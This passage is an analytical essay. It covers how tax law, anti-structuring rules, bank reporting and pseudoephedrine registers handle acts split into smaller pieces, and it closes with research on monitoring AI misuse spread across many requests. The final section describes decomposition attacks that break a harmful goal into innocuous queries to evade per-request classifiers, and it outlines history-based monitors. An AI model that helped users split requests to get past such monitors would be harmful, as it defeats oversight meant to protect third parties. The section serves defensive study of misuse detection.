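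None of the tests sets a time limit. Courts tend to reserve the binding commitment test for cases like *Gordon*, where the steps are years apart and a taxpayer's liability might otherwise remain uncertain indefinitely. Under the other two tests, a short gap is evidence of a plan but doesn't prove one, as shown by two cases in which McDonald's bought out franchise owners with its own stock. In *McDonald's Restaurants of Illinois v. Commissioner* (1982), the owners sold the stock after about six months and had meant to do so all along, so the Seventh Circuit combined the steps. In *Penrod v. Commissioner* (1987), the owners sold within nine months, but the Tax Court kept the steps separate because it believed they had originally intended to keep the stock.

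A delay between steps sometimes matters because something could have happened during it. The Journal of Accountancy describes a couple, the Sendas, who put stock worth $2.75 million into family partnerships and gave their children large shares of the partnerships. They valued these gifts at only $0.7 million, partly because an interest in a family partnership is hard to sell. The courts treated the gifts as gifts of the stock itself because the Sendas had carried out both steps at practically the same time. In *Holman v. Commissioner* (2008), the parents waited six days between the steps, and the Tax Court treated the steps as separate because the stock's price could have changed in the meantime.

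The doctrine doesn't always favour the government. In *King Enterprises* and the Illinois case, the taxpayers wanted the court to combine the steps because that would lower their tax. This is one reason to think of the doctrine as a method of classification more than a punishment for avoidance.

### A gift that passes through a relative

Suppose a mother sends $19,000 to her daughter and $19,000 to her daughter's husband, who passes his share on to the daughter. In 2026 a donor can give each recipient up to $19,000 without filing a gift tax return. If both payments count as gifts to the daughter, she has received $38,000, of which $19,000 is a taxable gift. The mother would probably owe no tax right away, because she has a lifetime exemption of $15 million, but she would have to file a return and use up some of that exemption.

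The three tests can give different answers, depending on what the mother and the husband had agreed.

| What happened | Binding commitment | End result | Mutual interdependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The husband signed an enforceable contract to pass the money on | One gift | One gift | One gift |
| The mother asked him beforehand to pass it on, he agreed informally, and he did so the same day | Separate gifts | One gift | Probably one gift |
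| The mother hoped that he would pass it on but told nobody, and he did | Separate gifts | Arguable | Probably separate gifts |
| The mother meant him to have it, and a month later he decided to give it to his wife for a car | Separate gifts | Separate gifts | Separate gifts |

The second row is the most realistic form of avoidance, and the binding commitment test misses it. The third row is difficult because only the mother had a plan. The husband's gift was his own choice, and the mother's gift to him would still have made sense if he had kept the money. Her bank statement would look the same in all four rows, but his would show whether he paid out the money the same day or a month later.

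A court might not use the three tests, because the gift tax expressly covers indirect gifts. The Tenth Circuit's *Heyen v. United States* (1991) involved a similar plan on a larger scale. Jennie Owen wanted to give bank stock to her family without paying gift tax. She transferred it in blocks worth slightly less than $10,000, the exclusion at the time, to 29 people, most of whom signed their certificates in blank so the banks could reissue the shares to her relatives. Some had agreed to this in advance, but others didn't know they were receiving a gift and thought they were just helping with a stock transfer.

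Two of the 29 never signed and kept their shares. Owen's daughter, the executor of Owen's estate, argued that this proved the recipients had been free to do as they liked, so all 29 gifts were genuine. The court disagreed and upheld the tax on the 27 blocks that reached the family. The trial judge had already removed the tax on the other two. The judges looked at the substance of the transfers rather than their form, and relied on evidence that Owen had intended her family to have everything. One of the banks had at first reissued the other two blocks to the family and paid it the dividends, which suggested that nobody had expected a recipient to keep anything.

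Owen had the same intention for all 29 blocks, but only 27 produced an indirect gift. The gift tax applies to what a person gave and to whom, so a failed plan can leave nothing to recharacterise. Under the structuring statute, by contrast, an unsuccessful attempt is still an offence.

The married couple would be a harder case for the government than Owen's 29 recipients, because people commonly give presents to a son-in-law and spouses often move money between themselves. *Estate of Bies v. Commissioner* is closer to the couple's situation. According to Quimbee's account of the case, a mother gave stock worth $10,000 a year to each of her sons and their wives. Her lawyer prepared the certificates giving the wives the stock at the same time as those moving the wives' shares to the sons. The Tax Court treated the wives' shares as indirect gifts to the sons. The certificates were evidence of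 a plan, which would be missing if a husband merely transferred money to his wife.

Donors can also create extra exclusions by making gifts on each other's behalf. In *Schultz v. United States*, the Fourth Circuit (1974) considered two brothers who gave equal numbers of shares to their own children and to each other's. Each claimed a separate $3,000 exclusion for every nephew and niece. The court treated each man's gifts to his brother's children as gifts to his own. No shares passed through a middleman, so a court that traced only one brother's gifts would have found nothing odd.

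### Limits on rewriting a transaction

Judges can ignore steps in a transaction but are reluctant to invent new ones. In *Grove v. Commissioner* (1973), a businessman gave shares in his company to a university and kept the right to income from the gift for life. The company later bought the shares back from the university. The government argued that the company had really bought them from the businessman, who had then given the university cash. The Second Circuit rejected this account because it described events that had never happened and because the university had been under no obligation to sell.

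The Tax Court reached a similar conclusion in *Esmark v. Commissioner* (1988). The oil company Mobil wanted an energy business owned by the conglomerate Esmark, so it bought Esmark shares from the public and exchanged them with Esmark for the business. The government wanted to treat this as if Esmark had sold the business for cash and used the cash to buy back its own shares. Esmark had never received any cash, and the court held that the government was inventing steps rather than combining them.

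The distinction isn't always clear. In *Commissioner v. Court Holding Co.* (1945), a corporation negotiated the sale of an asset, then transferred the asset to its two shareholders, who completed the sale to the same buyer. The Supreme Court taxed the corporation as the seller, although on paper the shareholders had sold it. The best explanation for why the result differed from *Grove* and *Esmark* is that the corporation had negotiated the deal itself, whereas in those cases the parties' actions gave less support to the government's version.

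Some courts also refuse to disregard a legal form that Congress deliberately created. *Summa Holdings v. Commissioner*, a 2017 Sixth Circuit decision, involved a domestic international sales corporation (DISC), a type of company that Congress created to lower exporters' taxes and that need not do any real business. The family that owned Summa, an exporting company, arranged for its retirement accounts to own a DISC. Summa paid commissions to the DISC, which paid dividends to the accounts, where the money could grow tax-free. The government treated the payments as dividends from Summa to the family, followed by excessive contributions to the accounts. The court ruled for the taxpayers because they had used both the DISC and the accounts as the law allowed, even if Congress had never considered combining them.

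### The economic substance doctrine

Courts also use a related rule, the economic substance doctrine, to deny tax benefits from a transaction that has no real effect or purpose apart from tax. A judge uses the step-transaction doctrine to decide what counts as one transaction, and the economic substance doctrine to decide whether that transaction deserves its tax benefits. For a long time, some appeals courts required a transaction to have both a real economic effect and a business purpose, others accepted either, and a third group weighed various factors.

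Congress settled that disagreement in 2010 with § 7701(o) of the tax code. Where the doctrine is "relevant", a transaction has economic substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from federal income tax effects, and the taxpayer also has a substantial purpose for it other than those effects. The section defines "transaction" to include a series of transactions. It covers only income tax and, for individuals, only business or other income-producing activity, so it would not apply to the mother's gifts.

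Congress did not define "relevant". It told courts to decide relevance as if § 7701(o) did not exist, but earlier judges had not treated it as a separate issue.

The U.S. Tax Court first ruled on this point in *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025). Sunil Patel, an eye surgeon, set up two small insurance companies to insure his own medical businesses. Over four years the businesses paid them more than $4.5 million in premiums and deducted the payments from taxable income. He kept buying commercial insurance against many of the same risks during those years, for $68,000 to $106,000 a year. His assistant once wrote to ask what was "the max" he could pay in. Slightly more than half of each insurer's premiums went into a pool with other insurers, and much of that money came back within a year.

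Judge Jones, whose opinion 17 other judges joined, held that whether the doctrine is relevant is a separate question from the two-part test, because otherwise the word "relevant" would have no function. She looked for earlier cases where courts had applied the doctrine to similar arrangements. She found several about insurance, including one very like the Patels', and concluded that the doctrine was relevant. The Patels then failed both parts of the test.

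### *Liberty Global*

The Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026) involved a gap in a 2017 tax law. Liberty Global, a US telecommunications company with a British parent, controlled a Belgian business, Telenet, through foreign subsidiaries. US owners generally had to pay tax each year on such a subsidiary's earnings, but only if they still owned it on the last day of its tax year. US companies could often deduct dividends paid from foreign earnings. Liberty Global's advisers noticed that if the company sold Telenet just before the year ended, certain earnings would escape the annual tax but still qualify for the deduction.

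They designed a four-step plan called Project Soy, which the companies carried out over four days in December 2018. The first three steps reorganised Telenet's ownership and funding in ways that created $4.8 billion of "earnings and profits" for tax purposes. In the fourth, a Liberty Global affiliate sold its interest in the Belgian group to the British parent on 28 December. The earnings let Liberty Global treat the $2.4 billion gain on the sale as a dividend, which it deducted in full. Liberty Global sued the government for a refund of nearly $110 million.

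Liberty Global admitted that the first three steps had not meaningfully changed its economic position and had no substantial purpose except tax. It argued only that the economic substance doctrine wasn't relevant. Some of the steps were the kind that a congressional committee had called basic business transactions, such as choosing how to fund a company or setting up a corporation.

On 21 April 2026 the court ruled against Liberty Global by two votes to one. Judge Murphy held that Project Soy as a whole was the right unit of analysis, so the plan was not exempt just because some parts might be ordinary on their own. Otherwise, he wrote, advisers would soon learn to protect any scheme by including a basic transaction in it. Liberty Global had also admitted that it probably would not have taken the first three steps if it had not been planning the sale. It thus came close to conceding that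 the steps were mutually interdependent, which made the unit easier to identify than in most disputes.

The majority held that the doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer uses the tax code mechanically to get a benefit that Congress did not intend. Judge Eid, dissenting, thought this would give the government a "blank check" to attack any transaction it disliked. In her view, the doctrine matters only when the provision granting a benefit depends on economic reality or motive. For example, a deduction for a "loss" requires a real loss, and *Gregory* required a real reorganisation. No such condition applies to the date on which someone sells a company. She relied on *Cottage Savings v. Commissioner* (1991), in which the Supreme Court allowed deductions for losses from a sale made for tax reasons because the losses were genuine.

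Judge Eid asked what each provision required, so she examined the steps one at a time. Judge Murphy asked whether Congress had intended the outcome, which required looking at the whole plan. Eid rightly observed that the government would have accepted the earnings as real, and taxed them, if the sale had happened on 31 December. But the government objected to the steps in combination, because only together did they let the same earnings escape one tax and reduce another.

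They also read *Summa Holdings* differently. Murphy thought that Congress had expressly approved a company without substance in that case, while nothing in the 2017 law approved anything like Project Soy. Eid pointed out that the Sixth Circuit was willing to assume the combination in *Summa* was an oversight, and said this made no difference. Her reading seems closer to the Sixth Circuit's reasoning, although the facts of the two cases do differ in the way Murphy described.

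Commentators divided along similar lines. Federal Tax Procedure's *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (2026) defended the majority and called the company's steps "farcical". The law firm Davis Polk complained that the decision gives little guidance and is in tension with *Patel*. The tension is easy to overstate. *Patel* rejected the trial judge's view in *Liberty Global* that relevance adds nothing to the two-part test, but Murphy's own standard does add something to that test, since Congress sometimes intends to reward transactions that have no economic substance. *Patel*'s approach is more predictable, because a taxpayer can look up how courts have treated similar transactions.

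On 17 August 2026 the Tenth Circuit refused to rehear the case, with Eid and two other judges dissenting. Liberty Global then had 90 days to ask the Supreme Court for review, unless it obtained an extension. There was no public sign of a petition by early December. The majority's broad view of relevance therefore binds courts in the Tenth Circuit, which covers six western states. Elsewhere, the Tax Court follows *Patel* unless the appeals court for the case has ruled otherwise.

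### The British safeguard

Britain's general anti-abuse rule, enacted in the Finance Act 2013, has a different safeguard for ordinary tax planning. It applies to arrangements that have a tax advantage as a main purpose, but only if they are abusive, meaning that entering into them or carrying them out "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" under the relevant tax law. Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. A judge may personally find a scheme unreasonable, but the rule does not apply if another person could reasonably regard it as reasonable.

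The Act lists factors to consider, including whether the results fit the policy behind the tax provisions, whether the steps are contrived or abnormal, and whether the taxpayer meant to exploit a shortcoming in the law. The tax authority has to prove abuse. Before it uses the rule, it must normally get an opinion from an independent advisory panel. Courts must take that opinion into account but need not follow it.

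Project Soy might well fail this test, since Liberty Global took steps whose only purpose was to exploit a mismatch in the law. Eid's dissent would not necessarily save it, because she thought the tax code allowed the plan, and a plan can be allowed without being reasonable in light of Congress's policy. The test would better protect the mother who gives money to her son-in-law, at least if she had no arrangement with him, because many people would regard that as perfectly normal.

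The American doctrine has no equivalent margin for reasonable disagreement. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation (2026), which supported Liberty Global's request for a rehearing, complained that the US tax authority, the IRS, had refused to issue guidelines on when it would consider using the doctrine and had chosen "regulation by litigation" instead. Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* (2026) reports that business groups also asked for a meaningful threshold because they feared challenges to routine transactions that comply with the tax code. These groups would benefit from narrower rules, but they are right that the relevance standard leaves taxpayers to predict what a court will think Congress intended.

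### Why criminal law needs more warning

Most of these rulings only change how much tax somebody owes. Gregory paid roughly what she would have paid if United had given her the shares directly. When a court combines steps that a taxpayer honestly thought were separate, the mistake costs the taxpayer money, which is easier to justify than a prison sentence.

The government often has to prove more to impose a penalty than to collect the tax. The jury in *Heyen* found that the daughter had intended to evade gift tax when she filed the return, which supported a fraud penalty of $28,836.03 on top of $57,672.05 in tax. However, *Tax Court Addresses Economic Substance and Disclosure Penalties in Micro-Captive Case* (2025) reports that practitioners describe the penalty for transactions without economic substance, which is 20 per cent of the unpaid tax, as strict liability because intent does not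 matter. Bloomberg Tax's *Microcaptive Case Warrants Harsher Tax Penalties, Court Says* (2026) reports penalties of 40 per cent for Curtis Kadau, another owner of a small insurer.

The 40 per cent rate applies only when the taxpayer has not adequately disclosed the transaction. Someone who is unsure of the law can therefore halve the penalty by describing the relevant facts on the return. Under *Patel*, the description must offer more than a clue, but it need not cover everything. Disclosure partly makes up for the rule's uncertainty. A person who worries that a series of acts might be a crime can't normally reduce the sentence by describing them to the authorities in advance.

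Due process also limits how judges can reinterpret a criminal statute after the event, because the Constitution requires criminal laws to give ordinary people fair notice of what they forbid. In *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964), two Black students had refused to leave a drugstore lunch counter in South Carolina. The state's trespass law prohibited entering premises after a warning not to, and nobody had warned the students before they went in. The state's highest court upheld their convictions by reading the law to cover staying after a request to leave. The US Supreme Court reversed, because a court may not expand a criminal statute unforeseeably and then apply the new meaning to past conduct. In *Gregory*, the justices denied an exemption to someone who had met every term of its definition. A judge who convicted a defendant by similar reasoning would face a serious objection under *Bouie*.

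Prosecutors can still rely on substance over form to charge people who use sham transactions to evade tax, but they generally have to prove wilfulness, which protects those who honestly misunderstand the law. In *United States v. Dahlstrom* (1983), the Ninth Circuit overturned the convictions of people who had promoted tax shelters based on foreign trusts, partly because no court had clearly ruled that the shelters were illegal. Later courts have often distinguished the case, particularly where defendants lied about the facts, but the concern behind it is sound, because it is better for people to learn in a civil case than in a criminal one that several lawful-looking steps count as one transaction.

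Open-ended aggregation would make the notice problem worse, because people would have to guess which of their acts a court might later combine, as well as how it would judge them together. Congress reduced this difficulty for cash transactions by requiring a purpose to evade, but five justices in *Ratzlaf* still doubted that people would expect the conduct to be a crime. Congress can also specify in advance which acts count together, as it did with the 12-month dollar total that can double the maximum sentence for structuring. Depositors can calculate whether they have passed that total, but Liberty Global's executives could not look up how many steps a court would count as one transaction.

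## What happened when rules against splitting were enforced

The ban on structuring covers lawful money as well as the proceeds of crime, so its effect on people like the café owner depends on which cases investigators pursue. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) pursued many of them through civil forfeiture, which lets the government take property connected with an offence without charging the owner. Agents usually get a judge's warrant first, which requires probable cause, or reasonable grounds to believe that the offence occurred. To keep the money, the government must prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence.

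### Whose money the IRS took

Between 2005 and 2012, the IRS seized more than $242 million in over 2,500 suspected structuring cases, according to *Seize First, Question Later*, an analysis of IRS data by the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against civil forfeiture. The IRS made more than five times as many seizures in 2012 as in 2005. The Institute for Justice found that in at least a third of the cases, the agency alleged nothing beyond a series of cash transactions under $10,000.

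The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, read the case files for its 2017 report, *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds*. It started with 431 investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which the IRS had used a civil process to seize assets, mainly because of structuring. The auditors randomly selected 306 of these and dropped five that turned out not to fit. In another 23, they couldn't tell where the money came from, often because the files were sealed or incomplete.

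Of the remaining 278 cases, 252 (91 per cent) involved lawful money. The IRS had identified tax violations in 21 of those, which left 231 cases with no evidence of any offence except the alleged structuring. The government kept $17.1 million from them. Most of the 252 cases involved businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations.

The 91 per cent figure covers only civil seizures made mainly for structuring, so it leaves out cases that agents could base mainly on a drug or fraud charge. Agents also had little reason to look for other crimes. Some prosecutors' offices encouraged "quick hit" seizures, in which the government took the money, negotiated a settlement and moved on, and the IRS generally didn't refer the owners to its tax auditors. Some of the money that looked lawful may therefore have been linked to crimes that didn't appear in the files.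 But the IRS's manual described the purpose of its seizures as disrupting criminal enterprises, and the agency had evidence of such an enterprise in very few of these cases.

Agents relied mainly on the pattern of transactions. TIGTA obtained warrant applications or similar documents for 235 cases and counted what they contained.

| What the document contained | Share of 235 cases |
|---|---|
| Transactions between $9,000 and $10,000 | 89% |
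| Transactions on consecutive days | 86% |
| Several transactions on one day | 64% |
| Interviews with bank staff about what the customer knew | 40% |
| CTRs that the bank had filed on a day's combined total | 37% |
| Some single transactions above $10,000 | 29% |
| An interview with the owner before the seizure | 3% |

The single transactions above $10,000 are awkward for the government, since a customer who was trying to avoid reports would not normally make them.

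Agents interviewed most owners, but usually after seizing the money, and often on the same day, before the owner knew about the seizure. In 141 of the 229 interviews TIGTA reviewed, the owner knew that large cash transactions required some kind of form and admitted keeping transactions under $10,000 on purpose. Many of these people had probably broken the law as Congress rewrote it in 1994. In the cases the IRS chose, then, the pattern was reasonable evidence of structuring but poor evidence of the crimes the programme was meant to fight.

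In 54 cases the owner gave an explanation that the auditors considered reasonable, for example that the shop's insurance did not cover larger amounts of cash. In 43 of those, TIGTA found no sign that the IRS had taken the explanation into account. The judges who signed the warrants had not heard these explanations. TIGTA did not argue that agents should always question owners before seizing money, because an owner who is warned can move it. An AI provider that sees a suspicious pattern of requests faces a similar choice between asking the user first and suspending the account immediately, although it can restore an account more easily than a shop can replace its working capital.

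Courts rarely tested the evidence afterwards. Only one of the 252 owners with lawful money pursued the case to a judge's decision, and she won because the government had filed its complaint late. In 37 investigations, the government appeared to have offered not to prosecute in return for a settlement. The agencies involved also had a financial interest. Of the $57.5 million forfeited from civil structuring seizures made in fiscal years 2012 to 2015, the government had approved $25.3 million for other agencies by the end of that period, nearly all of it for state and local ones.

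Vocatura's Bakery, a family business in Norwich, Connecticut, lost more than $68,000 in this way in May 2013. According to the Institute for Justice, whose lawyers represented the owners, the IRS acted because the bakery had deposited cash in amounts below $10,000. Three years later, the IRS still had the money and had not brought the case before a judge. It was threatening to investigate almost every part of the bakery's finances, which the lawyers saw as an attempt to justify the seizure after the fact. The government returned the money in 2016.

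### The limits of 2014 and 2019

On 17 October 2014 the IRS announced that it would stop seizing money from lawful sources for structuring alone, unless there were exceptional circumstances and a senior official approved. The New York Times (2014) published a critical report on the seizures eight days later. The report noted that the new policy would not apply to past seizures, so the bakery's case could continue. The Justice Department adopted a similar policy in March 2015.

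Investigations with civil seizures for structuring fell from 241 in fiscal year 2012 to 171 in 2014, then to 22 in 2015. The drop is good evidence that the policy changed what agents did, but it doesn't measure how many people were splitting deposits, or how many had avoided doing so because they feared losing their money.

From June 2016 the IRS sent about 1,861 letters inviting people who might have a claim to forfeited money to ask for it back. It had received 454 petitions by the time of TIGTA's report. TIGTA wanted the IRS simply to repay the 231 owners in its sample, partly because some might not want to deal with the government again. The IRS disagreed that it owed them anything as a group. Its head of criminal investigation replied that the Act "does not differentiate between legal or illegal sources", according to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing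 anti-structuring cases*. He was right about the statute, so it was partly up to Congress to fix the problem.

Members of both parties wanted a limit in law because an agency can reverse its own policy. They reintroduced a bill to set one four days after TIGTA reported, according to Money Laundering News (2017). Congress enacted the limit in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The IRS may now seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or if someone structured it to conceal another crime. The agency must try to notify the owners within 30 days. An owner who then asks for a hearing gets the money back unless a court finds probable cause for both the structuring and the link to other crime. The court normally has another 30 days to make that finding.

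The 2019 Act restricts seizures by the IRS, the fastest way to punish people for splitting, but does not change the offence. A prosecutor can still charge the café owner who split $38,000 because she was afraid of burglars, but the IRS can no longer seize the money just because she split it.

### How many reports investigators use

Reporting affects millions of people, far more than the few thousand affected by seizures. US businesses filed roughly 167 million currency transaction reports (CTRs) in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Suspicious activity reports (SARs) are less common: more than 36 million SARs and 322 million CTRs were filed since 2001, according to the findings in a 2025 House bill reproduced by LegiPlex.

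Law-enforcement agencies opened about 5.4 per cent of the decade's CTRs through FinCEN's search portal. Some agencies also download the reports into their own systems. In 2023, the latest full year, agencies opened fewer than 3 per cent of the decade's CTRs through the two routes combined.

The other reports still have some value, because an investigator cannot know in advance which customer will matter. GAO surveyed the 327 agencies with direct access, and 60 per cent responded. It found that nearly all used CTRs and considered them important. The IRS reports that in fiscal year 2025 nearly 80 per cent of its criminal investigations had a main subject who appeared in a SAR, and nearly 67 per cent had one who appeared in a CTR.

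These percentages probably overstate the reports' importance, because anyone who runs a busy restaurant is likely to appear in a CTR whether or not the report helps an investigator. A better measure is the share of investigations that began directly with a bank's report, which was 11.7 per cent. The filings seem more useful for building existing cases than for finding new ones.

GAO calculated that the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had been adjusted for inflation since 1972, and that this adjustment would have cut the number of CTRs by at least 90 per cent in every year since 2014. GAO could not tell from this how many useful reports would be lost. FinCEN had no performance goals for CTRs and so no agreed measure of whether they worked.

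Aggregating transactions caused some of the trouble. Banks told GAO they were unsure when to start recording who had brought in the cash, since a customer with $3,000 might return with $8,000 that afternoon. Some banks recorded everyone, some began at $500 and some waited until a single transaction passed $10,000. One large bank had seen reports with more than 750 parties. Investigators said such reports can combine unrelated transactions and make the money harder to follow. Adding activity to a file helps only if it is related to the rest, and the same would be true of an AI user's requests.

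### Why banks report too much

A bank that reports an innocent customer loses some staff time, but the safe harbour protects it from being sued, whereas its regulator may penalise it for failing to report a guilty one. If a report cost $200 to prepare and an examiner's objection to a missing report cost the bank $100,000, a bank that cared only about cost would file whenever it put the chance of an objection above one in 500, even if it thought the customer was almost certainly honest. This is called defensive reporting, because the bank files more to protect itself than to inform anyone.

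GAO found a fairly clear example of defensive filing in the rules on exemptions. Banks may stop filing currency transaction reports on certain low-risk customers, but representatives of large and regional banks said they rarely exempted them because an exemption took more time, cost more and carried more compliance risk than filing. Many smaller banks said their customers did not qualify. GAO interviewed only 13 institutions. It is harder to know how many suspicious activity reports are defensive, because the form does not record how worried the bank was.

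Banks also learn little about which reports matter. America's Credit Unions (2025), a trade group, complained that writing the narrative part of a SAR takes a lot of time and that law enforcement gives limited feedback on whether the reports are useful. The group wants less paperwork, so it stresses the burden. But the lack of feedback would make over-reporting worse at any bank, because the only mistake the bank would hear about is failing to file a report.

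In October 2025, FinCEN and four banking regulators tried to change these habits by issuing guidance that amounts near $10,000 do not by themselves require a SAR. The IRS had cited such amounts in most of the documents TIGTA examined, though usually alongside other signs.

The same guidance explained that banks have no duty to review a customer again after every SAR. Banks and examiners had gradually come to assume this duty after FinCEN suggested in October 2000 that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. The guidance also confirmed that banks need not document a decision not to file, which had become another habit. Both points make it easier for a bank to leave an innocent customer alone. But the legal standard is unchanged, and a cautious bank can still decide that a run of $9,500 deposits gives it reason to suspect the customer.

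### Changes under way in 2026

In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed to address the regulator's side of the problem. Banks would have to identify their own risks and give higher-risk customers more attention than lower-risk ones. Once a bank had set up a proper programme, regulators could take major action over how it ran the programme only for "significant or systemic" failures, not isolated or technical ones. The banking agencies would also have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before a major supervisory action.

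This could give banks less reason to report defensively, since missing one customer would be less likely to bring a penalty. It also gives them more room to define risk in a way that excludes what they would rather not examine. FinCEN anticipated this and warned against "paper programs" that satisfy the wording of the rule without catching anything. Comments closed on 9 June, and the Federal Reserve published a matching proposal in July. The rules were still proposals in late October, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

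The regulators have encouraged banks to talk to their customers. A joint statement of 2 September 2026 confirmed that a bank may ask about the purpose of a transaction or the source of the money, as long as it does not reveal that a suspicious activity report (SAR) exists. A customer with a good explanation may therefore be able to give it before the bank files a report.

Reporting thresholds have moved in opposite directions. Along parts of the south-western border, a FinCEN order requires money services businesses, such as cheque cashers and firms that send money abroad, to file CTRs on cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000. Morrison Foerster notes that FinCEN renewed the order on 2 September until 1 March 2027, but dropped counties in California and Arizona and limited it to particular postcodes in Texas and New Mexico. PYMNTS reported that the higher limits the Treasury was considering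 in September would cover SARs as well as CTRs and were partly meant to help community banks. In November, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve abandoned a plan to lower the record-keeping threshold for some cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026).

A risk-based system can set a low threshold in a few risky places and a high one elsewhere, but the level also affects how easily anyone can recognise splitting. Many people spend or send $900 in cash for ordinary reasons, so a payment just under $1,000 is very weak evidence of an intent to avoid the threshold. Far fewer have ordinary reasons to deposit $29,000, so a series of such deposits under a $30,000 threshold would be stronger evidence. But with a threshold that high, a criminal with $25,000 would no longer need to split it.

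### A shared register for cold medicine

Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant in cold and allergy medicines that is also used to make illegal methamphetamine. A federal law passed in 2006 requires shops to keep it behind the counter, record each sale in a logbook and observe purchase limits of 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days per person. The limits apply to every buyer, so a pharmacist doesn't have to judge anyone's purpose.

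With paper logbooks, staff could see only their own shop's sales, so a buyer could get the maximum at one pharmacy and go to the next. Many states responded with an electronic register that links the shops. When a customer reaches the limit, the system alerts the clerk to stop the sale, even if all the earlier purchases were elsewhere. GAO's *Drug Control* (2013) reports that shops in the 17 states then using the main interstate register recorded about 18.7 million purchases from January to July 2012, while the system blocked about 500,000. Some blocks had other causes, such as the buyer's age or a previous conviction, and a block does not prove that the buyer meant to supply a drug maker.

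In the three states that had used electronic tracking longest, GAO counted "lab incidents", meaning police discoveries of drug laboratories, their equipment or their waste.

| State | Tracking since | Incidents in 2004 | Incidents in 2007 | Incidents in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 2008 | 622 | 310 | 1,758 |
| Oklahoma | 2006 | 914 | 114 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee | 2006 | 2,369 | 603 | 2,326 |

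Incidents fell after the first sales restrictions of 2004 to 2006, then rose again despite the registers. One reason was a new small-scale production method. The other was "smurfing", in which an organiser recruits people who each buy no more than the legal amount and hand it over. Incidents may have risen even faster without the registers, but the registers clearly did not stop the supply.

A register adds up purchases by identity, so it works against one person who visits ten shops under one name, but not against ten people who each visit one shop, since each looks like an ordinary customer with a cold. False identity documents also undermine it by making one buyer look like several. In Tennessee, a routine traffic stop led police to a group of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false identities over nine months. The register had blocked just one of their purchases.

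AI providers that shared records would have the same problem, because requests from several recruits, or from several accounts under false names, would still look unrelated unless their content or timing connected them.

Blocking also unexpectedly made investigations harder. Indiana and Tennessee had previously recorded excessive purchases without stopping them, and police could use the violation to get a search warrant. After the switch to automatic blocking, people stayed within the limit and became harder to identify. Police could still place a watch on someone they already suspected, and one Tennessee task force used an alert about a purchase to trace medicine to someone making drugs in Mississippi. A system that refuses every excessive request prevents some harm immediately but also removes the clearest sign of who is trying to cause it.

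### Registers compared with prescriptions

Oregon began requiring a prescription for the medicine in 2006, and Mississippi did the same in 2010. Under such a rule, a recruit has to persuade a doctor as well as stay under a limit, so recruiting more buyers is slower and more expensive. Lab incidents in Mississippi fell by 66 per cent from their peak, to about 321 in 2011. In Oregon they had already been falling and continued to fall. Officials in both states gave the prescription rule much of the credit.

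The comparison is weaker than it first appears. Oregon's incidents fell by almost 63 per cent between 2004 and 2005, before the rule began, and from 2005 to 2011 they fell by 76 to 94 per cent in every neighbouring state, none of which adopted the rule. Incidents also fell by more than half in most of Mississippi's neighbours from 2009 to 2011. Federal money for cleaning up laboratories ran out for much of 2011, which gave local police less reason to report incidents, so part of the fall may reflect reduced reporting.

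GAO tried to separate these influences for Oregon with a statistical model that compared states over time and adjusted for factors such as police numbers and drug arrests. It found that the prescription rule was associated with a fall of more than 90 per cent in the rate of incidents. Two earlier studies had not found such an effect, which GAO attributed to differences in methods and data. The Tennessee Comptroller of the Treasury (2014), the state's auditor, later found no conclusive relationship between particular purchase controls and the number of incidents. The best local evidence comes from Missouri, where incidents rose by nearly 7 per cent statewide from 2010 to 2011 but fell by almost half in the south-eastern area, where most communities had required prescriptions.

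Requiring prescriptions probably worked better than registers against small laboratories, though how much better is uncertain. The effect on the overall supply was limited, because Mexican trafficking organisations produced about 80 per cent of the methamphetamine Americans consumed, by federal drug officials' estimate. The prescription requirement also appeared to reduce demand for the medicine, and some of the people who stopped buying it must have wanted it for colds. GAO could not estimate what they lost, because nobody had adequate data on the cost of getting a prescription.

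## Experiments on detecting misuse spread over many requests

A monitor for AI requests, unlike a pharmacy register, has to work out which requests belong together. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to sell fake concert tickets and asks about ticket security features, home printing, photos for online listings and resale sites. A better classifier would not help much if it read only one of these questions, because the evidence of a plan is in the others.

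### How history-based monitoring works

History-based (or "stateful") monitoring screens each request together with earlier ones. The simplest version keeps a rolling window of a user's latest requests. Other versions keep only the most suspicious requests, however old, or a summary of each session. The history can cover one conversation, one account or many accounts.

A language model then typically reads the stored material with the new request and scores them together. The provider chooses the score that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more innocent users.

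*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind that Anthropic built for the feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. A single click doesn't show which, so the system summarises each interaction, then combines up to hundreds of summaries, usually from one user, into a report with a harm rating. The rating determines which reports go to a human reviewer. If a report seems to show a violation, the reviewer checks the prompts it cites and a random sample of others, and Anthropic can then warn or ban the user.

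Human raters judged 96 per cent of the single-interaction summaries accurate enough to decide whether there was harm. Sumers and colleagues do not report how many harmful users the system caught or how many innocent ones it flagged. OpenAI also combines automated and human review and considers severity and repeat behaviour, according to SC Media.

### The 2025 benchmark

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first tests of per-user monitoring for misuse spread over many requests. The researchers wanted questions that a well-guarded model would refuse and a weaker, unguarded model could not answer, because otherwise splitting a question would give a user nothing new.

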